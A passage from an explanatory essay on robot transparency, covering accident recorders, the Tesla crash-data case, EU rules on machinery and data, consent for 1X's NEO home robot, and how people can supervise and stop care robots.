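The log would have other gaps even without machine learning. "No reply detected" could mean that Ruth was asleep, that she had taken out her hearing aid, or that the microphone missed her answer. The log also can't show whether she took a tablet from the spare strip in her handbag.

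### What staged accidents found

*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) works through an invented case close to Ruth's. Rose, an older woman with a home-care robot, falls in her kitchen, and the robot doesn't raise the alarm. Its log shows that it kept losing its connection to the hub for the home's sensors. It had asked aloud for help with the connection, but Rose probably didn't understand the problem. The investigators conclude that the robot didn't cause her fall, and recommend that it alert a maintenance engineer next time. Because the researchers invented the evidence as well as the accident, the case illustrates their method but doesn't test it.

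They then tested it with real robots and volunteer actors. *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022) describes a pilot that April in which a man playing "Ross" lay on a kitchen floor while a Pepper robot moved around. Two investigators who didn't know the plot inspected the scene, read the log and questioned witnesses, who were not always reliable. They correctly worked out the robot's role. Investigators did so again in a full trial in July, according to the RoboTIPS project's website. In 2023, another team identified why a toy robot dog had misbehaved in a scenario involving a software virus.

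*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of a trial. A warehouse worker in a powered exoskeleton, a wearable robot that helps him lift, scuffles with a colleague, who falls. Later, while he is lifting boxes alone, the exoskeleton loses power and a box hits him in the face. The recorder was meant to store 12 values every second.

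All the values dropped to zero at the time of the second accident, so the investigators were confident that the power had failed. They couldn't determine whether the worker had pushed his colleague. The log recorded no arm movement during the scuffle, which suggested that he hadn't, but an unplanned fault had kept the muscle-sensor readings out of the log.

A broken recorder could also have produced the zeros. After the trial, the team recommended a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot is switched on and working. The investigators found the data hard to interpret and wanted a tool to plot or replay it. Engineers who work on humanoid robots want similar tools, including a slider for moving through a recording, according to *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026). The investigators also wished they had read the log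 before the interviews so they could have asked better questions. But they thought it was risky to start with the log, because a log is persuasive and covers only part of what happened.

None of these trials included a second team working without the log, so they don't show how much the log helped. Pepper also followed a predefined script in the full trial, so the trial's success doesn't show that investigators could explain the behaviour of a learned controller.

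### A crash record that went missing

A good recorder is little use to people who can't access its data. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone, looked down and ran a stop sign, according to Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025). The car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

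Electrek (2025), in an account openly hostile to Tesla, reports that the car sent the company a "collision snapshot" containing video and vehicle data within about three minutes of the crash, then deleted its own copy. It also reports that the police tried repeatedly to obtain the data and that Tesla took years to acknowledge the snapshot. At the 2025 trial, the manager of Tesla's Autopilot team said that the data loss was probably accidental but that he couldn't explain it, according to a summary from Singleton Schreiber, a law firm in the case.

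By then a hacker working for the victims' side had found the data on a chip from the car. The Spokesman-Review reports that Tesla later told the court it had had the data on its servers all along. Tesla's lawyer called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" and denied that it was intentional, according to PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit*.

The jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The case was still under appeal in July 2026, when 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) reported that three state attorneys general had asked the court to overturn the award or reduce the punitive damages.

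Ruth could be in a similar position if her robot uploaded its log and then deleted its own copy. A safer design would keep a copy on the robot and stop overwriting it after an accident. The robot could also give Ruth a receipt for every upload, listing the files and their fingerprints, so the maker couldn't later deny receiving them.

She would also need someone to read the log. Winfield and colleagues recommend an independent lead investigator and independent experts, with one of the maker's engineers on the team. But in 2020, when they wrote, Britain had no robot equivalent of its air accident investigators, and often the only option was to contact the manufacturer. They also note that aviation separates safety investigations from questions of blame so that people will speak openly. This separation makes sense for preventing future accidents, but Angulo needed the data to bring a claim.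 Robots probably need both a protected safety investigation and a way for injured people to get the log.

### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, applies from 20 January 2027. It might not cover Ruth's robot, because it excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment, and a home robot with Wi-Fi might be one of these. A maker would find it harder to claim this exclusion for a robot built for care homes.

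Where the regulation does apply, five of its requirements bear on transparency:

| What the maker must ensure | Which machines | Who gets the information |
|---|---|---|
| The machine communicates its planned actions, "such as what it is going to do and why" | Where relevant, those with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying independence | Operators, in a form they can understand |
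| It identifies the installed software that it needs to operate safely | All with such software | Available at all times in an easily accessible form |
| It blocks changes to settings or rules that could create a hazard, including changes it makes itself while learning | All | Nobody in particular |
| It logs interventions and new versions of safety software, for five years after each upload | All with such software | National authorities, on a reasoned request |
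| It records data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems, for one year | Those with self-evolving behaviour or logic | National authorities, on a reasoned request |

The duty to explain planned actions is the most useful to Ruth, but it has limits. It is one of several ergonomic principles for reducing operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress. It is unclear whether a learned controller counts as "self-evolving" if its weights stay the same between updates. Under the regulation, makers must come as close as they can to objectives that current technology may not allow them to meet. The maker of a learned controller might use this to excuse a poor explanation of the robot's reasons, since it is hard to show that a stated reason is true. The maker would have less excuse for not announcing what the robot is about to do.

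The two logs exist "exclusively" to show the authorities that the robot conforms to the regulation, so the regulation gives Ruth no right to read them. They also leave out much of what she would want to know. The one-year record covers safety functions, such as stopping before a collision, but probably not a decision to tell her daughter about a refused tablet. The five-year log would confirm that version 4.2 arrived on Monday, but the regulation requires only a log of versions, and an engineer would need the software itself to repeat Tuesday's failure.

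### What the Data Act gives users

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, is more useful to Ruth. As adopted in 2023, it gives users of a connected product the right to the data they generate by using it. The company holding the data must provide whatever is readily available, free and without undue delay, along with the information needed to interpret it. Ruth could also have the company send the data to someone she chooses, such as an independent engineer. Before the sale, the seller must explain what data the product generates and how the user can get it. Products that reach the market after 12 September 2026 must also make the data easily accessible by default.

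The right covers only data that the maker designed to be retrievable, so it doesn't require anyone to install an ethical black box. It also excludes information that a company derives from the data with complex proprietary algorithms. Ruth could probably get the arm's positions, but the maker might argue that the learned model's conclusions about the boxes are derived information. The maker can also demand safeguards for trade secrets and, in exceptional cases, refuse to hand them over. Even if the maker met its legal duty by giving Ruth a file of motor positions, she wouldn't be able to understand it.

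Ownership could cause trouble too. Under the Data Act, a user is someone who owns the product, has a contractual right to use it or receives its related services. If Ruth's daughter bought the robot and kept it in her own name, she may count as the user. The company would still need a lawful basis under data protection law before sharing Ruth's personal data with her. Ruth can ask for a copy of her personal data under that law, whoever owns the robot.

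A maker might refuse a Data Act request by citing the word "exclusively" in the Machinery Regulation. A more natural reading is that the word limits what the authorities may use the compulsory logs for, and doesn't cancel Ruth's rights to the same data under another law. Makers could avoid the argument by keeping a separate log for users.

### Moving machinery out of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. It originally listed machinery among the products whose high-risk AI would have to meet these requirements directly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to Section B of the Act's Annex I. Only a few of the Act's articles, such as those on classification and real-world testing, apply directly to high-risk AI in products listed there.

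The European Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which it adopts itself unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The acts must reflect the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems and its articles on quality management, log-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028.

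Supporters of the change want to spare makers from complying with two overlapping laws. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from the French occupational-risk organisation EUROGIP, explains that a manufacturer should no longer have to assess an AI safety component under one law and then the complete machine under another. The amending regulation also cites the particular nature of machinery and the part AI can play in innovation. A small robot company might reasonably prefer to spend the money for a second assessment on testing its robot in more kitchens.

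The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) says in Social Europe that sections of the machinery industry lobbied for the change, and that the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplication. The amending regulation's preamble supports the second point, since it lists provisions that let companies include AI checks in their existing procedures. The ETUC fears that the Commission will weaken the requirements as it transfers them. Makers can follow the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but the ETUC argues that a standard can't create a protection that the law doesn't guarantee. It gives the example of a forklift truck whose AI brake fails to recognise a person, leaving no record of whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault.

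The change didn't take away protection that workers already had, although the ETUC describes a two-year limbo. The same regulation postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements for all products on the first list until 2 August 2028, so they wouldn't have covered machinery any sooner if it had stayed there. The ETUC has a stronger case about what happens after that date. On the first list, the requirements would have taken effect automatically, whereas now they depend on the Commission finishing the delegated acts on time and leaving nothing out. EUROGIP also expects the result to depend on what those acts contain.

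Neither arrangement helps Ruth much. Most of the information the AI Act requires about high-risk systems goes to "deployers", a term that excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Ruth would therefore not count as a deployer when using the robot at home, though a care home would.

### Recording inside a home

A log that people can use to answer more questions also contains more of Ruth's life. Winfield and colleagues would ideally record both the raw sound of spoken commands and the robot's transcript of them. If Ruth said "not tonight" and the robot registered "at nine tonight", the recording would prove the mistake. But the same microphone could pick up her phone call to the doctor, or a visitor who didn't know that the robot was recording.

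Even a log without pictures or sound could show when Ruth goes to bed and which tablets she refuses. If her daughter can read the log, Ruth gains little from having told the robot to keep her refusals private. But recording less can make incidents harder to investigate, as it did after the warehouse scuffle, when investigators lacked the muscle-sensor readings.

A reasonable compromise is to treat different kinds of data differently:

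- *Decisions, software versions, changes to settings, and who was in control.* The robot keeps these for a year. They take up little space and answer many of the questions that arise after a fault.
- *Images and sound.* These stay on the robot, which overwrites them after a day. If a trip fails or Ruth presses a "keep this" button, it saves the few minutes before and after at full detail.
- *Labels.* The robot keeps one close-up of each packet it delivers for a month.

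The close-ups matter because if the robot delivers the wrong packet smoothly, no failure triggers a longer recording, and Ruth may not discover the mistake for a week. Sixty pictures of medicine labels would show which packets she received and reveal very little about her beyond her prescription.

Ruth should be able to read the whole log in plain language and decide whether her daughter, her pharmacist or the maker can see any of it. She should be able to delete pictures and sound, but not the list of who changed which setting. After a serious accident, an independent investigator should be able to copy the log from the robot without asking the maker.

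## Obtaining informed consent

Informed consent is permission that a person gives freely, knowing what they are agreeing to. A surgeon needs it before an operation, and the maker of Ruth's robot needs it before putting cameras, microphones and a moving arm in her home. Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues (2019), in *Robots and Transparency*, see transparency as a condition of consent, because people can make meaningful choices about a technology only if they know what it will do with their data. They take five elements of consent from the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress:

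1. nobody coerces the person;
2. the person has the capacity to decide;
3. somebody discloses the relevant information in an understandable way;
4. the person has opportunities to understand it;
5. the person actively authorises what will happen.

### How opacity undermines each element

Ruth's daughter might tell her that she has to choose between the robot and a care home. This puts pressure on Ruth, though it may also be a fair account of her options. The pressure is worse if Ruth doesn't know which of the robot's jobs depend on a remote operator. She then can't tell whether refusing operators would stop the robot from bringing her tablets or only from ironing, and she may agree to everything to be safe. The maker could list what stops working after each refusal, and make sure that medicine delivery always keeps working.

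Whether Ruth has the capacity to decide depends partly on the explanation she gets. In England and Wales, the test under the Mental Capacity Act 2005 is whether a person can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision. Ruth could weigh "someone at the company can see your kitchen between two and three", but she might not understand a paragraph about "teleoperative data capture". An obscure explanation can make a competent person look incompetent, and somebody else may then decide for her. To prevent this, the Act forbids treating her as unable to understand if she could follow an explanation suited to her circumstances.

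The disclosure should cover practical implications, risks, costs and benefits. The maker can't tell Ruth the risks if it keeps the robot's error rates secret, or if it has never measured them with the pharmacy's new boxes.

Even a clear notice won't help Ruth much if she doesn't realise there is anything to ask about. Felzmann and colleagues point out that people intuitively relate to robots as if they were living beings, so they may not expect a robot to collect and analyse data. Ruth may think of the robot as she would a nurse, who can look into her cupboard without keeping a photograph of it. Showing Ruth the pictures the robot took on its first trip would probably teach her more about its cameras than a leaflet would.

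Suppose Ruth then agrees to let the robot bring her tablets at eight. On its way to the cupboard, the robot films the letters on her table, and the company later uses the footage to train a new controller. Her consent to the tablets, however sincere, can't cover a use she had never heard of.

### What 1X has told NEO's buyers

On its product page, 1X calls the remote help that NEO's owners can book "Scheduled Expert Mode". Lights called "Emotive Ear Rings" show the robot's state, such as its battery level and attention. According to AINews, owners must actively consent each time an expert connects. Unpublished's *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores* reports that the ear rings change colour while an operator is active, and that the owner's "no-go zones" and the blurring of people apply to operators too.

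Approving each session is real authorisation, at least for the owner, because it is specific and recent. Training on the recordings, however, seems to be opt-out. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025) quotes 1X's FAQ, in which the company promises not to sell the data or profile the owner, and says that owners who don't want to help improve NEO "can always opt out". An owner who never finds that setting may contribute data without having agreed to it. The two permissions are also hard to separate. As Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) explains, every operator session is also a training example, so an owner who approves help with the laundry may be approving data collection too.

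Buyers who refuse operators could be left with a $20,000 robot that does little by itself. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that NEO could do only the most basic tasks by itself, such as opening a door, and that anything longer than 30 seconds was probably too much for it. Компьютерра reports that when journalists from the New York Times podcast Hard Fork tried NEO, it couldn't pick an object up off the floor and lost its balance, and a person had to finish its tasks. NEO may have improved since those trials.

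Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, has described the buyer's agreement in two ways that are hard to reconcile. He told the Wall Street Journal that anyone who buys NEO in 2026 is "okay with that social contract", since the company can't improve the robot without owners' data. The Jerusalem Post reports that 1X will ask everyone who pre-orders to agree that operators can look into their home. But in the same Journal interview, according to Road to VR, Børnich described privacy as a scale, with owners deciding how much data to share in return for a more useful robot. Perhaps buyers must agree to operator access but can choose how often to allow it. Buyers need a contract that settles this, because they can't rely on an interview.

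The documents that 1X published when it opened orders don't settle the question of informed consent. Under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), buyers declare that they have read the company's privacy policy and consent to it. The October 2025 version of 1X's *Privacy Policy* covers website visits, payments, cookies and job applications, but doesn't mention the robot's cameras, remote operators or other people in the home. However, a pre-order commits the buyer only to a $200 deposit. 1X plans to present separate Terms of Sale at the time of purchase, and those will have to cover the cameras.

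1X promised to make the first deliveries of NEO in 2026. On 3 November, Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, still called NEO "upcoming", though some employees were already using just a NEO head to control their homes. 1X does not appear to have announced a customer delivery since then, so its safeguards remain largely promises.

### Separating consent from the purchase

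A purchase can combine several decisions in one click. Ruth might want the robot and tolerate an operator once a month, but object to the company using video of her bedroom for training.

Felzmann and colleagues consider it ethically insufficient for users simply to accept terms and conditions. Users often have little choice, and the documents tend to be vague about what people most want to know but detailed about other things. At 200 words a minute, a 12,000-word contract takes an hour to read, and few buyers will read for that long. A July 2026 episode of Kim Komando's radio show, *$8K robot butler comes with hidden stranger*, warned that a person might be looking through a household robot's cameras, which buyers could learn only from the fine print. The critical blog post *The NEO Robot* calls on 1X to make it "crystal clear" to buyers that they are letting someone from a company work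 in their home and see everything the robot sees.

Staged consent would spread the decisions out, so that each comes when Ruth knows enough to make it:

| When | What Ruth decides |
|---|---|
| Before anyone pays | Whether she can accept what she won't be able to turn off, such as cameras that run whenever the robot moves |
| On the first day | Which rooms it may enter and whom it may contact |
| Before the first remote session | Whether an operator may see and hear her home, and at what times |
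| After a month | Whether the company may train on her recordings |

Each question would fit on a card, and the person asking could have Ruth explain it back in her own words. If she doesn't answer an optional question, the maker should treat that as a no.

But by the later stages, Ruth may depend on the robot and find it hard to refuse anything, so the maker has to present any condition it won't waive before payment is made. Too many questions can also teach people to say yes without listening, and they would then understand no more than if they had skipped reading the contract.

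Companies have a case for bundling, since a robot that learns from homes will improve slowly if few owners share their data. *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X's NEO humanoid* (Crowe, 2025) cites the robotics entrepreneur Kyle Vogt's observation that consumers sometimes accept privacy trade-offs more readily than expected, as they did with Airbnb and Uber. TechRadar asked its WhatsApp followers about a robot learning from data in their homes. Of the 870 who answered, 409 were unsure but thought a housekeeping robot would be "awesome", 340 thought it sounded awful and a total breach of privacy, and only 48 were happy for the robot to train in their home. The respondents chose themselves, so the proportions mean little, but people who disagree this much should get to decide about data sharing separately. A maker that needs the data could offer a discount for it, which would show buyers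 what refusing costs but put the most pressure on people who are short of money.

### Renewing consent after an update

The robot Ruth agreed to may be different a year later. Jang and colleagues promised that NEO would gain abilities with every update, and 1X later announced in a press release that it was starting to learn on its own. New abilities can bring new risks. For example, once a robot learns to open drawers, it can get at Ruth's letters.

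Under its October 2025 privacy policy, 1X can announce a material change by posting the new version on its website with a new date, unless the law requires more. That may do for cookies. If a maker handled changes to a robot in the same way, Ruth would have to keep checking the website to find out who could see into her kitchen. A better procedure would be:

1. The maker installs urgent security fixes at once and tells Ruth afterwards.
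2. It asks her again before any material change, meaning one that could affect what she does or whether she would accept the robot. Examples are a new group of people who can see her home, a new action that the robot takes without an instruction, and worse test results in conditions like hers.
3. Until she agrees, the robot keeps the old version, or runs the new one with the new ability switched off.

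The maker would decide which changes are material, and it has an interest in finding very few. Small changes can also add up: if each of ten updates raised the error rate under the kitchen lamp by one percentage point, the rate would climb from 20 to 30 per cent, though no single update seemed to matter. The maker should therefore compare each new version with the one Ruth last agreed to. A company also cannot maintain old versions for ever. It might promise to support them for two years, after which Ruth would have to accept the update or return the robot.

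If the robot learns in Ruth's home, it may change a little every day, and asking for her consent every day would be absurd. She could instead agree to limits on what it learns. For example, the robot might be allowed to learn where she keeps her cups, but not whom to call when she refuses a pill.

Ruth can stop future recordings, but she may not be able to remove what a model has already learned from old ones. The privacy lawyer Kathleen McGee told TechRadar that once a company has trained a model on someone's sensitive data, this is "virtually impossible to completely unwind". A maker could hold recordings for 30 days before training on them, but this would help only if Ruth changed her mind within that time.

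### When the user has dementia

Felzmann and colleagues note that developers often design assistive robots for people with dementia, but that ways of informing other users may not work for people with dementia. In 2019, researchers still had to gather evidence on what does work.

Ruth may still be able to make some of the decisions, so sending every question to her daughter would be a mistake. Ruth might get lost in a discussion of training data but still know that she doesn't want a camera in her bathroom.

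While she is well, Ruth can write down what she would want and name a proxy to decide for her later. In England and Wales, she could do this through a lasting power of attorney. The proxy needs all the information that Ruth would have needed, including what the robot records and how often it fails. Without it, her daughter's consent would be no more informed than Ruth's.

If Ruth pushes the robot away or cries out when it comes in, it should leave, whatever her daughter has signed. Ruth may also have forgotten agreeing to it, so each morning the robot could stop at the door, tell her it has brought her tablet, and wait for her to beckon it in. If she pushes it away, it should call someone who can find out whether she is refusing the tablet or was only startled. Otherwise, she could miss her medicine for days.

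A proxy can misjudge what Ruth would want and may have interests of her own. Ruth's daughter paid for the robot and might sleep better if it watched her mother all night. If the daughter also receives the pictures, she is deciding whether to give herself access to them, so someone else, such as Ruth's brother, should have to agree to that part.

Written instructions can also go out of date. Ruth might have ruled out cameras at night when she was 81, long before she began leaving the house at three in the morning. Her daughter would then have to choose between the wishes Ruth expressed when she was well and Ruth's safety now, and no feature of the robot can make that choice easier.

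### Whether the owner's approval covers everyone

1X's pre-order terms define "you" as the individual who places the order. If Ruth's daughter ordered a NEO for her, the daughter would make the agreement, while Ruth lived with the cameras. The daughter could also watch Ruth through the robot, since 1X advertises that owners can monitor their NEO through an app and pilot it from anywhere in the world. Requiring the owner's approval doesn't protect Ruth from the owner, so Ruth should hold the power of approval herself and be able to refuse her daughter as well as the company.

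An owner can make some decisions for everyone. Ruth doesn't need her nurse's permission to let a plumber in, and she may let a remote operator in to tidy the kitchen for much the same reason. But the nurse can see the plumber, who, unlike the operator, doesn't film her. Ruth can approve the robot's presence and its chores, but only the nurse can agree to having film of her kept or used for training.

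European data protection law also requires a company to tell people whose personal data it processes who it is, what data it holds, why and for how long, as Felzmann and colleagues explain. This applies even if those people are not its customers. However, NEO is due to reach American homes first, and TechRadar reports that only 20 US states had data privacy laws in April 2025.

Blurring only partly protects visitors. According to BGR, the operator can hear as well as see through NEO. If a neighbour came round to talk about her divorce, she would look blurred to the operator, who could still hear the whole conversation, including Ruth calling her by name.

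A visible signal would at least tell the neighbour that somebody is there. Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2026) describes how the company changed such a signal on its camera glasses, a light that shows when the wearer is taking a photo or video. Meta enlarged the light from 0.9 to 2 millimetres, made it blink, and had the glasses stop recording if someone covers it. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Meta was also making the camera shut off if someone had tampered with or destroyed the light. A robot's maker could likewise wire the cameras so that no operator can see through them while the light is off.

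NEO's ear rings are harder to interpret than Meta's light because they also show the battery level and the robot's attention. A visitor who has never seen a NEO can't know which colour means that a stranger is watching. Meta argues that a shutter sound loud enough for bystanders to hear would be impractical for its glasses. But a home robot already talks, so it could announce, "Someone at the company can see and hear you. Say 'stop' if you mind."

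A signal only gives notice, and some people can't act on it. A nurse whose agency sends her to Ruth's home can't easily leave when a light changes colour, and a four-year-old grandchild won't know what the light means. The agency could ask nurses for their consent before the first visit and send someone else if one objects. In the home, any visitor should be able to end a remote session by saying "stop", without asking Ruth first. A thief could also do this to avoid being watched, so the robot should tell Ruth whenever somebody ends a session this way.

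### Agreeing to a robot that nobody can fully predict

Nobody can tell Ruth everything a learned controller will do, but consent doesn't require this. Patients agree to operations without knowing how they will turn out. They need to know what the surgeon will and won't do, how often the operation goes wrong, and that they can still change their minds. Ruth can consent to a robot if she knows similar things about it.

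Ruth first needs limits that hold even when the learned controller behaves unexpectedly. If a dispenser releases only one dose at a time, the maker can promise that the robot will never carry two, but it can't honestly promise that the robot will never startle her. In its pre-order terms, 1X treats specifications and performance data as a general illustration of the product and doesn't guarantee that any robot will match them. Ruth would need a firmer commitment to the limits her consent depends on.

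A demonstration could make the limits easier to grasp. Felzmann and colleagues summarise work by Huang and colleagues on "critical states", the situations in which the robot's actions matter a great deal. Seeing what the robot does in these situations gives users a better idea of what it has learned and when to trust it. They don't need to know how it would act in every situation. Before Ruth agreed, an installer could show her how the robot responds to a torn label, to a firm "no", and to her lying on the floor. However, the installer can only demonstrate situations that somebody has recognised as critical, and a robot that performs well once may not do so the next time.

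Ruth also needs failure rates in a form she can judge. If a robot that scans each packet's barcode made two wrong deliveries in 1,000 evening trips, it would make about three in four years. She can compare that with how often she mixes up her tablets herself. The maker of a new robot won't have figures from real homes yet and should tell her so, and she might sensibly decide to wait a year.

A trial period would let a user learn things she couldn't learn from any notice, such as whether she can bear the robot's noise in the hall. For a month, the robot could bring her tablets while her nurse kept visiting, and she could return it for a full refund. But 60 trips in a month are too few to reveal rare faults, so she would still need the maker's test results.

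NEO's buyers can get their deposit back until 14 days after 1X invites them to complete the order, so the deposit may become non-refundable before they have seen the robot in person. Any right to return the robot afterwards will depend on the Terms of Sale. Renters can't easily withdraw either. Fortune (2026) reports a six-month commitment, which comes to $2,994 at $499 a month.

A refund would also be little use to Ruth if her family had cancelled the nurse when the robot arrived, because she could then return the robot only by going without help. To avoid this, the nurse's agency would have to keep Ruth's place open during the trial, and somebody would have to pay for that.

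## Giving supervisors enough information to intervene

Even if Ruth has agreed to the robot, somebody has to stop it if it comes through the kitchen door too fast or picks up the wrong packet. Ruth can do this when she is in the room and awake. When she can't, a remote attendant at the company, who watches several robots on a screen, might do it. A public authority doesn't see individual trips, but it can restrict every robot that runs the same software.

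| Supervisor | What they must know | How soon | What they must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, in the room | What the robot is about to do and how to stop it | Before it moves, or at once if something changes | Stop it, refuse the action and send it away |
| A remote attendant watching several robots | Which robot needs help, why, and what it can still do safely | Within a minute or so, while the robot waits | Keep it stopped, correct its instruction, or steer it if Ruth has agreed |
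| A public authority watching a fleet | How often robots cause harm or nearly do, in which conditions and with which software | Within a day for a dangerous pattern, monthly for the rest | Forbid a task, a place or a software version until the maker has fixed the fault |

Each supervisor needs both the information and the power to intervene. An attendant who sees the wrong packet in the robot's gripper but can only email the maintenance team cannot prevent Ruth from taking it.

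### Why an explanation can't replace a stop button

A robot moving at 1.4 metres a second, an ordinary walking pace, covers 2.8 metres while Ruth spends two seconds reading a message on its screen. That may be the whole width of her kitchen, and she hasn't yet reacted. If *v* is the robot's speed, *t* the time until she presses stop and *a* the rate at which it brakes, the distance it travels is

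*v* × *t* + *v*² ÷ 2*a*

Suppose that it brakes at 2 metres per second squared, and that Ruth takes one second to press the button once she has decided to:

| Speed | What Ruth does | Distance before the robot stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 m/s | Presses stop | 1.9 m |
| 1.4 m/s | Reads for two seconds, then presses stop | 4.7 m |
| 0.3 m/s | Presses stop | 0.3 m |
| 0.3 m/s | Reads for two seconds, then presses stop | 0.9 m |

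A better-written message might shorten reading time by half a second, in which the robot travels 0.7 metres at the higher speed. Slowing the robot down near people would reduce the distance it travels before a supervisor can intervene by far more. At 0.3 metres a second, it would take 33 seconds to cross a ten-metre flat instead of seven, but Ruth would hardly mind the delay.

The stop control should work without a password, menu or confirmation prompt, because Ruth may need it before she understands what is going wrong. An unnecessary stop delays her by a minute. She may be asleep or facing the other way, so the robot has to stop by itself when it detects someone in its path. She can use the button when its sensors miss something.

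But stopping isn't always safe. A robot that halts in a dark hallway could trip someone, and one that is steadying Ruth as she stands up mustn't let go. The maker has to decide what "stop" means for each task and show Ruth. Pagliarani and colleagues want a robot's fallback behaviour to be simple and recognisable.

They also propose a way for a robot to avoid some of these situations. Before moving, it would make a pessimistic estimate of its safety margin, set so that the real margin is smaller in no more than, say, 5 per cent of tests. If that estimate is zero or less, the robot should use its fallback. Ruth's robot might predict that it will pass her chair with 40 cm to spare, but if its pessimistic estimate is that it will touch her, it should wait until she has moved.

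The timing determines when Ruth should get each piece of information. If her chair is six metres from the cupboard, the robot reaches her in just over four seconds at walking pace. Saying "I'm bringing your tablet" takes about two of them, so it should speak before it sets off. More generally:

- *Beforehand:* anything Ruth couldn't take in quickly enough to act on, or that nobody can undo. This includes how to stop the robot, what it does when stopped, the conditions in which it often fails and, as Lyons recommends, when it might override her and why.
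- *At once:* signals with one meaning that she has already learned, such as a tone before the arm reaches out or a red light for a fault.
- *Later:* why it chose the left-hand box, or which software it was running. The robot can explain these once it is standing still.

### Losing track of a robot that seldom fails

A stop button is only useful to someone who notices the problem. *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy* (2018), a review of research on people and robots that share control, describes a trade-off. People who do nearly everything themselves know what is going on but may have too much to keep track of. When the robot does nearly everything, their attention drifts, and they may miss a fault, which researchers call complacency, or struggle to take back control after one. The review reports the direction of these effects but not their size, so a maker can't use it to predict how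 many wrong packets Ruth would miss.

Drivers have a similar problem. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in the United States, contrasts driverless cars with systems such as Ford's BlueCruise, which need an alert driver at all times. According to the institute, the monotony of supervising these systems can make drivers less attentive, and many drivers trust the technology too much.

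Ruth's task is even more monotonous. If her robot picks the wrong packet on one morning trip in 1,000, she can expect a mistake about once every three years. Suppose she catches 90 per cent of mistakes in the first month, when she reads every label, and 30 per cent a year later. The share she misses rises from 10 to 70 per cent, so she is seven times as likely to take a wrong tablet, although the robot's error rate hasn't changed.

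Displays can help, but their effect on workload varies. Workload rose for Helldin's participants but not for the people monitoring the robotic mule. Neither experiment ran for months in a home. Lyons warns against drawing strong conclusions from short studies with novices, since people who know a robot well may rely on it differently.

The review recommends training, clearer information about what the robot intends, and intermediate levels of independence. It also suggests that the robot could detect when a person's attention is flagging, though in Ruth's home this would mean monitoring her face all day. Similarly, Lyons proposes that the robot detect when its supervisor has too much to do and offer to do more by itself. This might help an attendant through a busy minute, but it also involves the attendant less in the task, which is how people lose track in the first place.

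Pagliarani and colleagues take the firmer view that a robot needing continuous monitoring isn't trustworthy, even if it is safe and does its job. On that view, the maker should ask for Ruth's attention only when she can use it. The maker can reasonably ask her to read one label before she takes the packet, but not to watch the robot on every trip.

### One attendant and twenty robots

Remote supervisors differ in what they can do. When one of Waymo's driverless taxis meets an unusual situation, it can contact a human agent through Waymo's Remote Assistance service for more information about its surroundings. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicles Final Statement of Reasons* (2018) describes a "remote operator" with more power, who can drive the car from elsewhere or bring it to a "minimal risk condition". Ruth should know which kind of attendant she has, because one who can only advise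 the robot may be unable to stop it.

Suppose one attendant looks after 20 home robots, and each robot calls for help twice an hour for a minute at a time. The attendant is then busy for 40 minutes of every hour, and if the calls arrive at random, a robot waits about a minute on average for an answer. A robot moving at walking pace could travel 84 metres in that time. The attendant therefore can't respond fast enough to stop a robot in an emergency, so the robot has to stop before it calls and remain safe until somebody answers.

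Calls from medicine robots will also cluster, because most people take their tablets at the same times. If four of the 20 robots get stuck at eight o'clock, the last one waits three minutes. The company can stagger the trips and answer the most urgent call first. But a robot may misjudge what is urgent. It might report an unreadable label without noticing that Ruth is on the floor, so she needs her own way to call for help.

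Nobody can read 20 reasoning traces at once, so the attendant's screen should show little until a robot calls for help. It could then show what the robot was trying to do, where it stopped, what Ruth last told it, and what it can safely do next. It also helps the attendant to know a robot's weaknesses. Lyons imagines a search-and-rescue robot that warns its operator that its sensors work poorly in mountains, so the operator can send another machine or a human search party. An operator who knows that someone has tampered with the ground sensors a robot relies on can take over more of the steering. Likewise, an attendant who knows that Ruth's robot misreads labels under the weak lamp might ask her to switch on the main light instead of telling the robot to try again.

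A message such as "Stopped at the cupboard, label unreadable" is enough for the attendant to make a first response without seeing into Ruth's home. The attendant can ask Ruth before turning on the camera. Ruth might agree in advance that the attendant can turn it on without asking if she falls.

Ruth and the attendant may also disagree. If she has pressed stop, the attendant shouldn't be able to restart the robot without her agreement, because otherwise the company could overrule her. If she doesn't respond, the attendant should leave the robot where it is and send someone to check on her.

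### Waymo's crash record

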